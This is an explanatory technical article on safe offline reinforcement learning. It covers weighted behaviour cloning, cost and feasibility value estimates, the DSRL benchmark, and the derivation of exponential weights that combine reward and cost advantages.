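# Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Weights that Favour Safe, High-Reward State-Action Pairs

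## Learning safe behaviour from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, to collect as much reward as possible. The program usually learns by trial and error, repeatedly acting, observing the reward and the next state, and adjusting the policy. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed set of records of earlier behaviour. Safe offline reinforcement learning also requires the learned policy to follow stated safety rules. One family of methods pursues both reward and safety by giving each recorded state-action pair (a situation and the action taken in it) a weight that is high when the action looks both safe and rewarding. These methods then train the policy to imitate the recorded actions in proportion to their weights.

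Learning from records avoids trial and error during training, which can cause the harm that safety rules exist to prevent. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take medicine as an example. Clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient and would not allow a partly trained one, but hospitals already hold records of treatments that physicians chose. The same problem arises in driving. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, also argue for working offline because exploration inherently risks breaking the constraints during training. Offline learning removes that risk only from the training phase, since the finished policy must still act in the world, where it has not yet been tried.

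Each record in the dataset contains a state s, the action a, the next state s', a reward r and a cost c. For a car, the state might be its speed and position, the action a steering angle and a pedal setting, and the reward the distance covered, with a cost of 1 whenever the car leaves the road. A trajectory is one complete run. The behaviour policy, written π_β, is the policy that produced the records. It is usually unknown and often a mixture, for instance of many drivers with different habits, so the dataset normally contains both safe and unsafe trajectories.

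### The constrained decision process

The standard mathematical frame for the problem is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, a cost function that is above zero when a step breaks a safety rule, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. In the notation of Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *FAWAC*, a trajectory τ has a return and a total cost:

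R(τ) = Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t)  and  C(τ) = Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t)

The task is to find the policy that maximises the expected return while the expected cost stays within a budget κ:

maximise E[R(τ)]  subject to  E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) allows several cost functions, each with its own limit; most work on the offline problem uses one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start, whereas the benchmark described below adds up an episode's costs without discounting. A limit on the discounted cost is therefore a different quantity from a budget for the whole episode, even when both have the same symbol.

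Learning algorithms break these totals down into values. The reward value V_r(s) of a state is the discounted reward that a given policy can expect from s onward. The action value Q_r(s,a) is the same expectation when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. Their difference is the advantage:

A_r(s,a) = Q_r(s,a) − V_r(s)

Replacing reward with cost gives V_c, Q_c and A_c. A positive reward advantage counts in favour of an action, and a positive cost advantage counts against it. Suppose a car approaches a bend under a policy that brakes two times in three and otherwise accelerates. Braking has a reward value of 9 and a cost value of 0.5, while accelerating has a reward value of 12 and a cost value of 5. The state therefore has a reward value of 10 and a cost value of 2. Braking has a reward advantage of −1 and a cost advantage of −1.5, while accelerating has a reward advantage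 of +2 and a cost advantage of +3. Every weighting method has to resolve such conflicts between reward and cost, and the methods differ mainly in how they do so.

### Actions outside the data

Nobody observes these values directly, so an algorithm estimates them from the records. The common way is to set the value of a recorded pair equal to its reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

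Q(s,a) ← r + γ Q(s', a')

Here a' is the action the new policy would take in the next state. Each record contains s, a, r and s', but the data provide evidence about a' only if the behaviour policy took that action in a similar situation. An action that the data do not contain for a given state is called out-of-distribution, and *For SALE* (2023) describes its value as "effectively a guess".

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error and explained why it does not average out. Some estimates are too high and others too low, but an algorithm that looks for the best action picks the ones that are too high. If ten unseen actions are all truly worth 5 and their estimates scatter between 3 and 7, the maximum will be near 7. That overestimate then feeds into the estimate for the preceding state,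 and so on backwards through the trajectory. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program would soon try the overrated action, receive a lower reward than expected and correct the estimate, but it cannot do this when it learns only from a fixed dataset.

The experiments used a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, and DDPG, a standard algorithm of the time that learns a policy and a value function together. In the most informative experiment, two copies of DDPG learned at the same time from the same million steps of data, but only one of them controlled the robot. The other copy did much worse in every trial. Since the algorithm and the data were identical, the cause was probably the mismatch between the recorded actions and those the second copy would have taken. Even when given a million steps from a trained expert, DDPG drifted towards actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates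 diverged and it failed to learn. DDPG has no safeguard against extrapolation, so these results are evidence against the naive approach but not against offline learning in general.

For cost, the bias is in the opposite direction, because a search for the least costly action favours actions whose cost is underestimated. An action missing from the data can look harmless because the data contain no accident that followed it. Such errors matter more when a policy must stay within a cost budget. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that small biases in value estimates rarely affect overall performance in ordinary offline learning, whereas underestimated costs lead to reckless policies and overestimated costs to overly cautious ones.

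The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups the remedies under three principles: keep the policy close to the behaviour policy, penalise high values for actions without support in the data, or learn only from actions in the dataset. Weighted imitation follows the third.

### Behaviour cloning and weighted cloning

Behaviour cloning ignores rewards and costs and simply imitates the data. It adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which means maximising the sum of log π(a|s) over all recorded state-action pairs. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the result is the behaviour policy itself. The method never needs the value of an unseen action, so extrapolation error cannot arise. But it copies bad actions as closely as good ones, so if a quarter of the recorded drivers speed on a certain road, the cloned policy speeds there a quarter of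 the time.

Weighted cloning changes one thing. Each pair enters the sum with a weight w(s,a):

maximise Σ w(s,a) log π(a|s)

The effect on the policy follows from a short derivation, which Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, set out in full. Take a single state. In a large dataset, action a makes up a share π_β(a|s) of the records there, so the sum for that state is proportional to Σ_a π_β(a|s) w(s,a) log π(a|s). The probabilities π(a|s) must add up to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier η enforces this. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero gives

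π_β(a|s) w(s,a) / π(a|s) = η

for every action. The ratio is thus the same for all actions, and because the objective is strictly concave when the weights are positive, there is only one maximum. Solving for π(a|s) gives the identity on which the whole family of methods rests:

π(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) · w(s,a)

Suppose the behaviour policy takes a safe action 70% of the time and a risky one 30% of the time, and the safe action carries three times the weight. The new probability of the safe action is 0.7·3 / (0.7·3 + 0.3) = 87.5%. The weights multiply the odds of the safe action by three, from 7 to 3 up to 7 to 1. The starting odds matter as much as the multiplier. If the behaviour policy took the safe action only 10% of the time, the same weights would raise it only to 25%. Raising the probability from 70% to 99% would require giving the safe action about 42 times the weight of the risky one.

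Weights affect the ideal policy only through their ratios within each state, so a weight that depends on the state alone leaves the policy unchanged. Weighting removes an action only if the action's weight is zero, and it cannot add an action to which the behaviour policy gives zero probability. This last restriction protects the policy from out-of-distribution actions, but it also limits what weighting can achieve. If no recorded driver ever braked before the bend, no choice of weights will produce a policy that brakes there. The method's performance is therefore limited by the data's coverage, which is how well they represent the states and actions that a good policy would visit.

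The same formula also follows from the constrained problem. Koirala and colleagues maximise the expected reward advantage while limiting cost and how far the new policy may depart from π_β, and find that the best policy is the behaviour policy multiplied by a weight. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, start from a stricter notion of safety and reach the same form with a different weight. Weighted cloning turns this formula into a trained neural network.

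The network only approximates the identity. If some drivers in the data pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy that describes its actions by a single bell curve cannot reproduce that data, because the best-fitting curve centres somewhere between the two. Partly for this reason, Zheng and colleagues use a diffusion model, a type of generative model that can represent distributions with more than one peak.

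Imitation can also lead a policy outside the data. The identity applies to the actions in each recorded state, but small mistakes can carry the policy into states that no trajectory contains, where it makes further mistakes. Levine and colleagues present a known result on how fast these mistakes accumulate. Suppose every state in the dataset is labelled with the best action and the cloned policy errs on a fraction ε of such states. Over an episode of H steps, the best possible guarantee on the expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the program could collect labels in the states that its own policy visits, the guarantee would grow only with Hε. For an error rate of one in a thousand and an episode of 1,000 steps, the first guarantee allows a mistake at every step, and the second allows about one in the whole episode. These are worst cases, and in many tasks small mistakes do little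 harm, but the result explains why a policy cloned from safe records may be unsafe.

### The DSRL benchmark

Most of the experimental evidence in this field comes from one collection, DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu and colleagues published in 2023. It contains more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks in three simulators. SafetyGymnasium supplies 21 of the tasks. In 16 of these, a simple robot called Point or Car has to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or circle an area while avoiding hazards. In the other five, simulated animals and walking robots must move fast without exceeding a speed limit. BulletSafetyGym adds eight running and circling tasks with shorter episodes, and MetaDrive adds nine driving tasks in which collisions, leaving the road and speeding count as unsafe.

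For the robot tasks, Liu and colleagues trained many policies under different cost limits, pooled the trajectories and removed some where many had similar reward and cost. The behaviour policy is therefore a deliberate mixture of cautious and reckless behaviour, probably more varied than the logs of a working system. In the navigation tasks, the starting layout is random, and some trajectories earn high reward with no cost because the path to the goal happened to be clear. A method that gives these trajectories a high weight may be favouring easy layouts rather than good actions.

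Two measures make the tasks comparable. Normalised reward places a policy's average return R_π on a scale between the lowest and highest returns on record for the task:

normalised reward = (R_π − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

Normalised cost is the average episode cost divided by the budget, with a tiny constant added to both to avoid dividing by zero when the budget is zero. A policy counts as safe when its normalised cost is at most 1, and among safe policies, higher reward is better.

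Averaged over the SafetyGymnasium tasks, a policy cloned from the whole dataset reached a normalised reward of 0.46 at a normalised cost of 3.03, about three times the budget. Liu and colleagues also cloned only the trajectories that had stayed within budget, in effect giving those a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero. The resulting policy was safe on average, with a cost of 0.75, but its reward was about a quarter lower, at 0.34. On CarCircle2, one of the circling tasks, its cost was still 3.38, although every trajectory it had imitated was within budget.

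Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same cost budgets. Liu and colleagues average results over budgets of 20, 40 and 80 for SafetyGymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues use a single budget of 10 for SafetyGymnasium and 5 for the other two simulators. On the task CarGoal1, cloning the whole dataset has a normalised cost of 0.33 in the first paper and 1.54 in the second, so the same method on the same data counts as safe in one and unsafe in the other. Averaging over budgets can also hide a failure. A policy with a cost of 30 per episode under every budget has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 for budgets of 20, 40 and 80. The mean is 0.875, which counts as safe even though the policy exceeds the tightest budget by 50%.

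The rule also allows single violations, even serious ones. Under a budget of 20, a policy that runs nine episodes without any cost and a tenth with a cost of 150 averages 15 and passes with a score of 0.75. An average suits harms that add up, such as wear on a machine, far better than it suits a collision. Zheng and colleagues call a limit on expected cost a soft constraint and consider it unacceptable where safety is critical, since any positive limit leaves some chance of a violation. Keswani and colleagues also note that such a limit does not address violations at individual states. Both groups build their methods on state-wise safety, which allows no violation at any step.

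## How safety and reward are scored

Every weighting method starts by estimating how much reward and how much danger each recorded state-action pair leads to. DSRL supplies the reward and cost of each step, but an action's consequences may appear many steps later. A car that enters a bend too fast may leave the road three steps afterwards, so the cost is recorded later than the mistake that caused it. The estimates therefore have to account for later steps, without relying on the values of actions that the data do not contain.

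### Reward: implicit Q-learning

One way to stay within the data is to compute the update r + γQ(s', a') using the next action a' that the behaviour policy took, instead of one chosen by the new policy. This avoids guessing the value of unseen actions, but it yields the value of the behaviour policy, including its mistakes. If most recorded drivers take a wrong turning after a good shortcut, the shortcut gets a low value.

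Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, proposed a method that also uses only recorded actions but estimates what the better ones would bring. Both Zheng and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues use it for their reward scores. It learns the state value by expectile regression, a lopsided form of least squares:

minimise Σ |ω − 1(u < 0)| · u²,  where u = Q_r(s,a) − V_r(s)

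The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when the action's value is below the current state value and 0 otherwise. Errors are therefore weighted by ω for actions above the state value and by 1 − ω for actions below it. When ω = 0.5, the state value is the ordinary average of the action values. For example, if a state has two equally common actions with values 0 and 1, and ω is 0.9, the loss is proportional to 0.9(1 − V)² + 0.1V², where V is the state value. This is smallest when 0.9(1 − V) = 0.1V, which gives V = 0.9.

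The algorithm then fits Q_r(s,a) to r + γV_r(s') by ordinary least squares, and it alternates between this fit and the one for V_r. Neither fit evaluates an unseen action, because computing V_r(s') requires no next action and V_r is trained only on recorded state-action pairs.

Kostrikov and colleagues use a separate state value rather than apply the lopsided loss directly to r + γQ(s', a'). The direct approach would be simpler, but it would overvalue actions that sometimes lead to good states by chance. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. Ignoring discounting, the action is worth 5, but a lopsided fit to the individual outcomes would put it at 9. A separate state value avoids this by limiting the lopsided loss to differences between actions and using the ordinary loss to average over chance outcomes.

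Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as ω approaches 1, the state value approaches that of the best action with support in the data, and that it never exceeds this value. At lower settings, the result also depends on how common the good action is. If a share p of the recorded actions is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the state value is

V = ωp / (ωp + (1 − ω)(1 − p))

With ω = 0.9, a good action that makes up 10% of the data gives a state value of 0.5, and one that makes up 1% gives only 0.08. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the result as approximating the value of better-than-average actions, not of the best one. Raising ω brings the estimate closer to the best action's value but makes the regression harder. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for simulated walking robots and 0.9 for a four-legged robot in a maze. The best setting depends on the task and dataset, as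 *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) points out, and is hard to find without trying out the policy.

Implicit Q-learning helps most when no single trajectory in the data is good from start to finish. On six maze tasks, most of which require joining parts of different trajectories, it scored 378 in total, where 600 would mean reaching the goal every time. A method that learned the value of the behaviour policy and made only one improvement to that policy scored 125. On nine walking tasks, whose data contain many nearly optimal trajectories, implicit Q-learning scored 692 and the one-improvement method scored 685. Datasets for safe reinforcement learning may well resemble the mazes, since the safe part of one trajectory and the rewarding part of another can together form a route that no single trajectory contains.

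### Three measures of danger

Danger can be scored in more ways than reward, because one might want to measure several aspects of it. For example, a recorded run might have four steps with costs 0, 0, 0 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.9.

The immediate cost is 0 for the first three steps. Scoring actions by this cost would penalize only the last one, even if the violation had become unavoidable much earlier.

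The discounted future cost, or cost value, is 0.9³ = 0.729 at the first step and rises to 1 at the last, so the actions that preceded the violation also receive a cost. But this single number combines probability, severity and delay, so a certain violation three steps away scores the same as a 72.9% chance of an immediate one. It also depends on what the policy does afterwards. If a driver enters the bend at a reasonable speed and then accelerates off the road, the behaviour policy's cost value also penalises the reasonable entry.

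The feasible value measures the worst violation that would still occur under the safest possible behaviour from here on. It comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a system can stay out of danger. The calculation needs a function h(s) that is zero or negative when the state satisfies the safety rule and positive when it breaks it. The feasible value of a state is

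V_h*(s) = min over policies π of max over times t of h(s_t),  starting from s

Q_h*(s,a) is the same quantity when the first action is a. A state is feasible when V_h*(s) ≤ 0, meaning at least one policy can avoid every future violation, and the feasible region is the set of all such states. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) defines an action a as feasible in state s when Q_h*(s,a) ≤ 0.

DSRL records costs but no function h, so Zheng and colleagues construct one, with h = −1 for every state without a cost and h = 25 for every state with a cost. The worst value on the example run is then 25, and the first action has a hazard of 25 if nothing done afterwards could have prevented the violation. If braking in the first state would have led to a run without violations, that state's feasible value is −1, and the state is feasible although the recorded action was not. The state is infeasible only if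 no other action avoids the violation. Determining whether it is feasible requires other recorded actions from the same or similar states, not just the cost of a single run.

To compute the feasible value from single transitions, Zheng and colleagues use a variant of the usual update, the feasible Bellman operator:

Q_h(s,a) ← (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s')},  with V_h(s') = min over a' of Q_h(s', a')

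The maximum carries the worst violation back to earlier states, whereas the ordinary update adds up costs. The discount factor γ makes repeated updates converge to a single value, which approaches the exact feasible value as γ approaches 1. A γ below 1 pulls the value slightly towards the current h. The table applies each measure to the example run, assuming that no alternative action would have avoided the violation.

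| Step | Cost of the step | Discounted future cost | Feasible value, exact | Feasible value, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.729 | 25 | 17.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 25 | 20.06 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 25 | 22.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 |

With discounting, an unavoidable violation k steps ahead gives a value of −1 + 26γ^k. For γ = 0.9, this is negative when the violation is more than 30 steps away, so the state would wrongly appear feasible. Zheng and colleagues use γ = 0.99, which raises the limit to 324 steps. Violations rarely become unavoidable that far in advance, so discounting probably does little harm here.

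### Estimating the feasible value from data

If the minimum in the update were taken over all possible actions, it would favour unseen actions whose hazards are underestimated. Zheng and colleagues therefore reverse the lopsided loss, so that errors are multiplied by the larger factor when an action's hazard is below the state value. With two equally common hazards of 0 and 1 and a setting of 0.9, the state value is 0.1 instead of 0.9. The calculation again uses no estimates for unseen actions. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses the same reversed loss to learn from recordings of extreme driving.

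The setting matters more here than it does for reward, because the reward value of a state serves mainly as a baseline for comparing actions, whereas the sign of the feasible value decides whether the state counts as feasible. If half the recorded actions in a state are safe, with a hazard of −1, and half lead to an unavoidable violation, with a hazard of 25, the state value at ω = 0.9 is 1.6, so the state counts as infeasible. About 74% of the recorded actions would have to be safe for the value to reach zero. At ω = 0.99, 20% would be enough. If violations had h = 1 instead of 25, 10% would be enough even at ω = 0.9.

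Experiments support the direction of this calculation. In a small navigation task, Zheng and colleagues found that lower settings produced a smaller, more cautious feasible region. *V-OCBF* (2025), which learns a related safety function with the opposite sign, reports that the estimated safe region grows as the setting rises from 0.5 to 0.99, and treats the larger region as more accurate. Marking a feasible state as infeasible reduces reward, while marking an infeasible one as feasible makes the policy pursue reward when it should be limiting damage. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues accept a region that is somewhat too small. They chose the value 25 because their method worked best when the average feasible value was near zero, a condition they could check without running the policy.

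The lopsided estimate can also make safe actions look inconsistent with their states. In theory, a state's feasible value is the minimum over its actions, so an infeasible state cannot have a safe action. Keswani and colleagues therefore discard recorded pairs that combine an infeasible state with a safe action. But in the example above, the safe half of the actions would show this combination even with perfect estimates of the action values, because using 0.9 instead of 1 leaves the state's estimate above the minimum. Some of the discarded pairs may therefore contain actions that a safe policy should learn.

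Random outcomes are harder to handle. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) notes that reachability analysis typically treats the policy as deterministic, and the definition above takes the worst value along a single future. The regression for Q_h, however, averages over the next states in the data. If an action leads to a violation with probability q and is otherwise safe, its hazard is about 26q − 1, which is negative when q is below 1 in 26. An action with a 3% chance of a crash would therefore count as safe, although the stated aim is to allow no violations. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method has difficulty with disturbances and probabilistic constraints.

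All these estimates contain learning errors. Like Zheng and colleagues, Keswani and colleagues train two networks for each action value. They use the lower reward estimate and the higher hazard estimate, so disagreement between the networks counts against an action in both scores.

### Testing the feasible value against the cost value

Zheng and colleagues tested whether using the feasible value is worth the extra effort by comparing it with a cost value. Their method, FISOR, uses the feasible value to divide states into feasible ones, where the weights favour reward, and infeasible ones, where they favour lower hazard. The alternative version uses the cost value to make this division. The table gives the normalised reward and cost for all eight BulletSafetyGym tasks.

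| Task | Reward, feasible value | Reward, cost value | Cost, feasible value | Cost, cost value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntRun | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| BallRun | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CarRun | 0.73 | −0.33 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| DroneRun | 0.30 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 5.12 |
| AntCircle | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BallCircle | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| CarCircle | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 2.16 |
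| DroneCircle | 0.48 | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

The version with the feasible value earned more reward than the version with the cost value on every task. On CarRun, the version with the cost value scored −0.33, which is below the worst return in the dataset.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to estimation error near zero. Costs are never negative, so a state from which a policy can avoid all violations has a cost value of exactly 0. A neural network will rarely output exactly 0, and even a tiny positive error makes a safe state look infeasible. The feasible value is near −1 for safe states and near 25 for states where a violation is unavoidable, so moderate errors don't change its sign. In the small navigation task, where simulating the safest manoeuvre from each state gave the true feasible region, the feasible value recovered that region well. The cost value, with a threshold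 of 0.001, marked far too many states as infeasible. A policy has little opportunity to collect reward when almost every state is classed as unsafe.

This explains the low rewards but not the unsafe policies that the cost value also produced in DroneRun and CarCircle. Errors in the cost value may have given the policy wrong information about which states to avoid. The test also covers only one simulator and one use of the cost value, which is to check feasibility by whether the value is near zero. A less strict threshold might have recovered some of the lost reward. A method that uses the cost value to compare actions, or keeps it within a positive budget, does not need to identify exact zeros.

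### Inferring cost from undesirable trajectories

All the scores so far assume that every step has a cost label. It is often easier to give examples of bad behaviour, such as recordings of cars running red lights, than to write a cost function. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns from two sets of high-reward trajectories without any reward or cost labels. The small non-preferred set contains high-cost trajectories, while the large union set contains trajectories with all levels of cost.

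A neural network assigns each state-action pair a cost between 0 and 1. For a short clip from each set, it adds up the discounted costs to obtain totals C_N and C_U. The probability that the non-preferred clip is the worse one is then

P = exp(C_N) / (exp(C_N) + exp(C_U))

Training adjusts the network to maximise P. Totals of 2 and 1 give a P of 73%, and totals of 4 and 1 give 95%, so the network learns to assign higher costs to behaviour typical of the non-preferred set. An additional loss term encourages similar internal representations for steps from the same clip. Training assumes that every non-preferred clip is worse than every union clip, which is sometimes false, but the assumption only needs to hold on average.

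Since P depends only on the difference between the totals, adding the same amount to every step's cost does not change P for clips of equal length. Such labels can therefore be used to rank behaviour, but not to determine a limit on acceptable cost, such as a budget of ten collisions. They also cannot separate danger from other differences between the two sets. For example, if all the red-light recordings came from one city, driving in that city might look costly.

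Burnwal and colleagues compared the learned costs with the true ones on six DSRL tasks. Total costs per trajectory matched well on Walker2d-Velocity, Ant-Velocity and PointCircle2, but only partly on Swimmer-Velocity, PointGoal1 and PointButton1. The difference in cost between non-preferred and union trajectories may partly explain this, as non-preferred trajectories had almost five times the cost of union trajectories on Walker2d-Velocity, but only 1.4 times on Swimmer-Velocity. However, the ratio is about two on both PointGoal1 and PointCircle2, so it does not explain why the costs matched less well on PointGoal1. When Burnwal and colleagues gave their method the true costs instead, results hardly changed on the velocity tasks and improved on PointCircle2. On PointGoal1 and PointButton1, the learned costs already produced low-cost policies, but these earned less reward than the policies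 learned with the true costs.

The examples must cover the dangers that matter. On PointCircle2, performance fell steadily as the non-preferred set shrank from 50 trajectories to 5, and as the share of wrongly included trajectories grew from none to half. The method and every alternative in the comparison failed when the non-preferred trajectories had low reward as well as high cost. Burnwal and colleagues explain that a few dozen examples cannot represent the many ways to earn little reward, such as standing still or driving in circles.

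OSIL clones the union set and adds a penalty proportional to the estimated future cost of the new policy's actions, rather than turning its score into a weight. That estimate involves actions outside the data, so the extrapolation problem returns. Even so, OSIL produced safer policies overall than three methods that used the same two sets to weight the imitation. The comparison does not show whether the penalty is better than a weight, because each method also learned a different score.

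### Preferences and safety labels

Human judgements can replace both scores. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, use pairs of trajectory segments. For each pair, a person indicates which segment does the task better and, separately, whether each one is safe. Their method, PreSa, learns no reward or cost function from these answers. It first clones the data to obtain a reference policy π_ref and then scores a segment by how much more probable the new policy makes its actions:

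score = Σ_t γ^t β log(π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t))

The method uses the ratio between the new policy and the behaviour policy as the weight, with the constant β setting the scale. Training adjusts this ratio until it agrees with the human answers. In weighted cloning, by contrast, the weight determines the ratio.

For safety, PreSa subtracts the average score of all segments from a segment's score and converts the result into a probability that the segment is safe. If the new policy makes each of a segment's five actions 20% more probable than the reference policy does, with γ and β equal to 1 and an average score of zero, that probability is 1.2⁵ / (1 + 1.2⁵), or 71%. Training maximises agreement with the preferences while requiring the average probability of the correct safety label to be at least δ. Raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 on the task BallRun reduced the normalised cost from 1.94 to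 0.09 and the reward from 0.35 to 0.19.

A preference ranks two segments but doesn't show whether either is safe, because both may be dangerous or both harmless. A safety label marks a segment as safe or unsafe without recording severity, so a scratch and a wreck count the same. Neither identifies which step was at fault. Both also cover only what happened within the segment. If a segment ends with a car at full speed just before a wall, it contains no violation, and a person who judges it by its contents will call it safe, although its final state is infeasible.

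In most of the experiments, Gong and colleagues replaced human labels with artificial ones, derived from DSRL's rewards and costs for 10,000 pairs of segments. They scaled the cost budget to the length of the segment, so with a budget of 20 for 1,000 steps, a segment of 100 steps counted as safe up to a cost of 2. The labels therefore reflect the true budget, which real people would not know. PreSa's average normalised cost was below 1 in all three simulators, but PreSa exceeded the budget on three of the ten reported SafetyGymnasium tasks. Cloning the trajectories whose true cost was within budget earned slightly more reward on those ten tasks, 0.27 against 0.22, and had a lower average cost, 0.63 against 0.78. Cloning only the safe segments raised the average cost to 1.20, possibly because a safe segment can come from an unsafe trajectory, though the two versions also used different amounts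 of data.

Gong and colleagues also collected answers from real people for two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. People judged 85% of PreSa's runs to be safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained on a single preference that combined task performance and safety. This favours asking about performance and safety separately, but each method had only ten runs for each of three random seeds, so the difference is only a few runs.

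## Exponential weights that combine reward and cost

Once each recorded pair has a reward advantage and a cost advantage, a method must combine them into a single weight. The most direct rule multiplies the cost advantage by a coefficient, subtracts the result from the reward advantage and takes the exponential of the difference. This weight is the exact solution of a small optimisation problem. Its derivation shows what the coefficient means and when the resulting policy respects a cost limit.

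### Deriving the weight

Koirala and colleagues state the problem for one state s at a time. Given a current policy whose advantages and cost value V_c(s) are known, they look for the new policy π with the highest average reward advantage, Σ_a π(a|s) A_r(s,a). The new policy must stay within limits on cost and on distance from the behaviour policy.

The cost limit is

V_c(s) + 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_a π(a|s) A_c(s,a) ≤ κ

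The first term is the expected cost of continuing with the current policy, and the second estimates the change from switching to the new one. The new policy will also act at every later step, so small increases add up. With γ = 0.99, an average cost advantage of 0.01 raises the discounted total by about 1. The estimate is approximate because it assumes the average advantage in s is typical of every state that follows. Rearranging the limit gives Σ_a π(a|s) A_c(s,a) ≤ κ̄(s), where κ̄(s) = (1 − γ)(κ − V_c(s)).

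The distance limit uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

D(π‖π_β) = Σ_a π(a|s) log(π(a|s) / π_β(a|s)) ≤ δ

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. It becomes infinite if π gives any probability to an action that the behaviour policy never takes.

The Lagrangian replaces each limit with a charge for using it up:

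L = Σ_a π A_r + ν(κ̄ − Σ_a π A_c) + λ(δ − D(π‖π_β)) + α(1 − Σ_a π)

The multipliers ν and λ cannot be negative, and α makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero gives

A_r(s,a) − νA_c(s,a) − λ log(π(a|s) / π_β(a|s)) − λ − α = 0

for every action. The last two terms do not depend on the action, so after solving for π(a|s) they merge into a constant Z(s) that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

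π*(a|s) = π_β(a|s) · exp((A_r(s,a) − νA_c(s,a)) / λ) / Z(s)

This solution is a maximum because the objective and the cost limit are linear in π and the divergence is convex. It has the form of the earlier identity, with the exponential as the weight.

One unit of cost advantage cancels ν units of reward advantage, so the multiplier ν determines how the actions rank. The multiplier λ is a temperature that sets how strongly the policy favours the highest-ranked actions. As λ approaches zero, the policy takes only the recorded action with the highest combined advantage, and as λ grows, the policy approaches plain cloning. In the exact solution, the constraints determine both multipliers. ν is zero if the policy meets the cost limit anyway, and otherwise just high enough to meet it. λ follows from δ in the same way. In practice, Koirala and colleagues fix λ in advance, so they no longer control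 the distance from the data directly.

The formula describes an ideal policy, and a neural network π_θ has to approximate it. Koirala and colleagues train the network to minimise D(π*‖π_θ), averaged over the recorded states. Only one part of this divergence depends on the network, namely −Σ_a π*(a|s) log π_θ(a|s). After substituting the formula for π*, this becomes an average over actions drawn from the behaviour policy, and the dataset consists of exactly such actions. Leaving out Z(s), the training objective is weighted cloning:

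maximise Σ exp((A_r(s,a) − νA_c(s,a)) / λ) · log π_θ(a|s), summed over all records

*AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) explains why the order of the two policies in the divergence matters. The order used here needs only samples from the behaviour policy. Minimising D(π_θ‖π*) instead would require the value of π_β(a|s) for actions that the network proposes, and hence a separate model of the behaviour policy. In the paper's experiments on a simulated running robot, such models fitted the data less and less well as new data arrived.

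### From reward alone to reward and cost

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) derived the earlier version without cost, where ν = 0, in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*. Their algorithm alternates between collecting data and fitting two regressions. One regression fits the state value to the observed returns, and the other fits the policy with exponential weights. An earlier method, reward-weighted regression, had used the exponential of the return itself. Subtracting the state value from the return before taking the exponential greatly improved performance in their experiments.

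In theory, this subtraction should make no difference, because it changes all the weights in a state by the same factor. It probably helps because the weights omit Z(s). Without the subtraction, a state in which every action earns a high return would dominate the network's training. *Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov et al., 2020) describes the subtraction as an approximate way to normalise each state, since Z(s) is hard to compute.

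Nair and colleagues and Wang and colleagues independently replaced the observed returns with learned action values. Wang and colleagues show why this matters with a choice between a gamble that gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and an action that always gives 0.9. Two thirds of the records contain the gamble. Weights based on observed returns favour the gamble at every temperature, because the winning gambles receive the largest weights. With the correct action values of 0.5 and 0.9, the reliable action is more likely than the gamble when the temperature is below about 0.58. Weights based on observed costs would likewise favour dangerous actions that happened to end well.

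Wang and colleagues also tried a binary filter, which gives a state-action pair a weight of one if its advantage is positive and zero otherwise. Neither the filter nor the exponential weight was consistently better. On a pole swing-up task, the filter scored 860 and the exponential weight scored 664, but on a humanoid running task, the filter scored 412 and the exponential weight scored 586.

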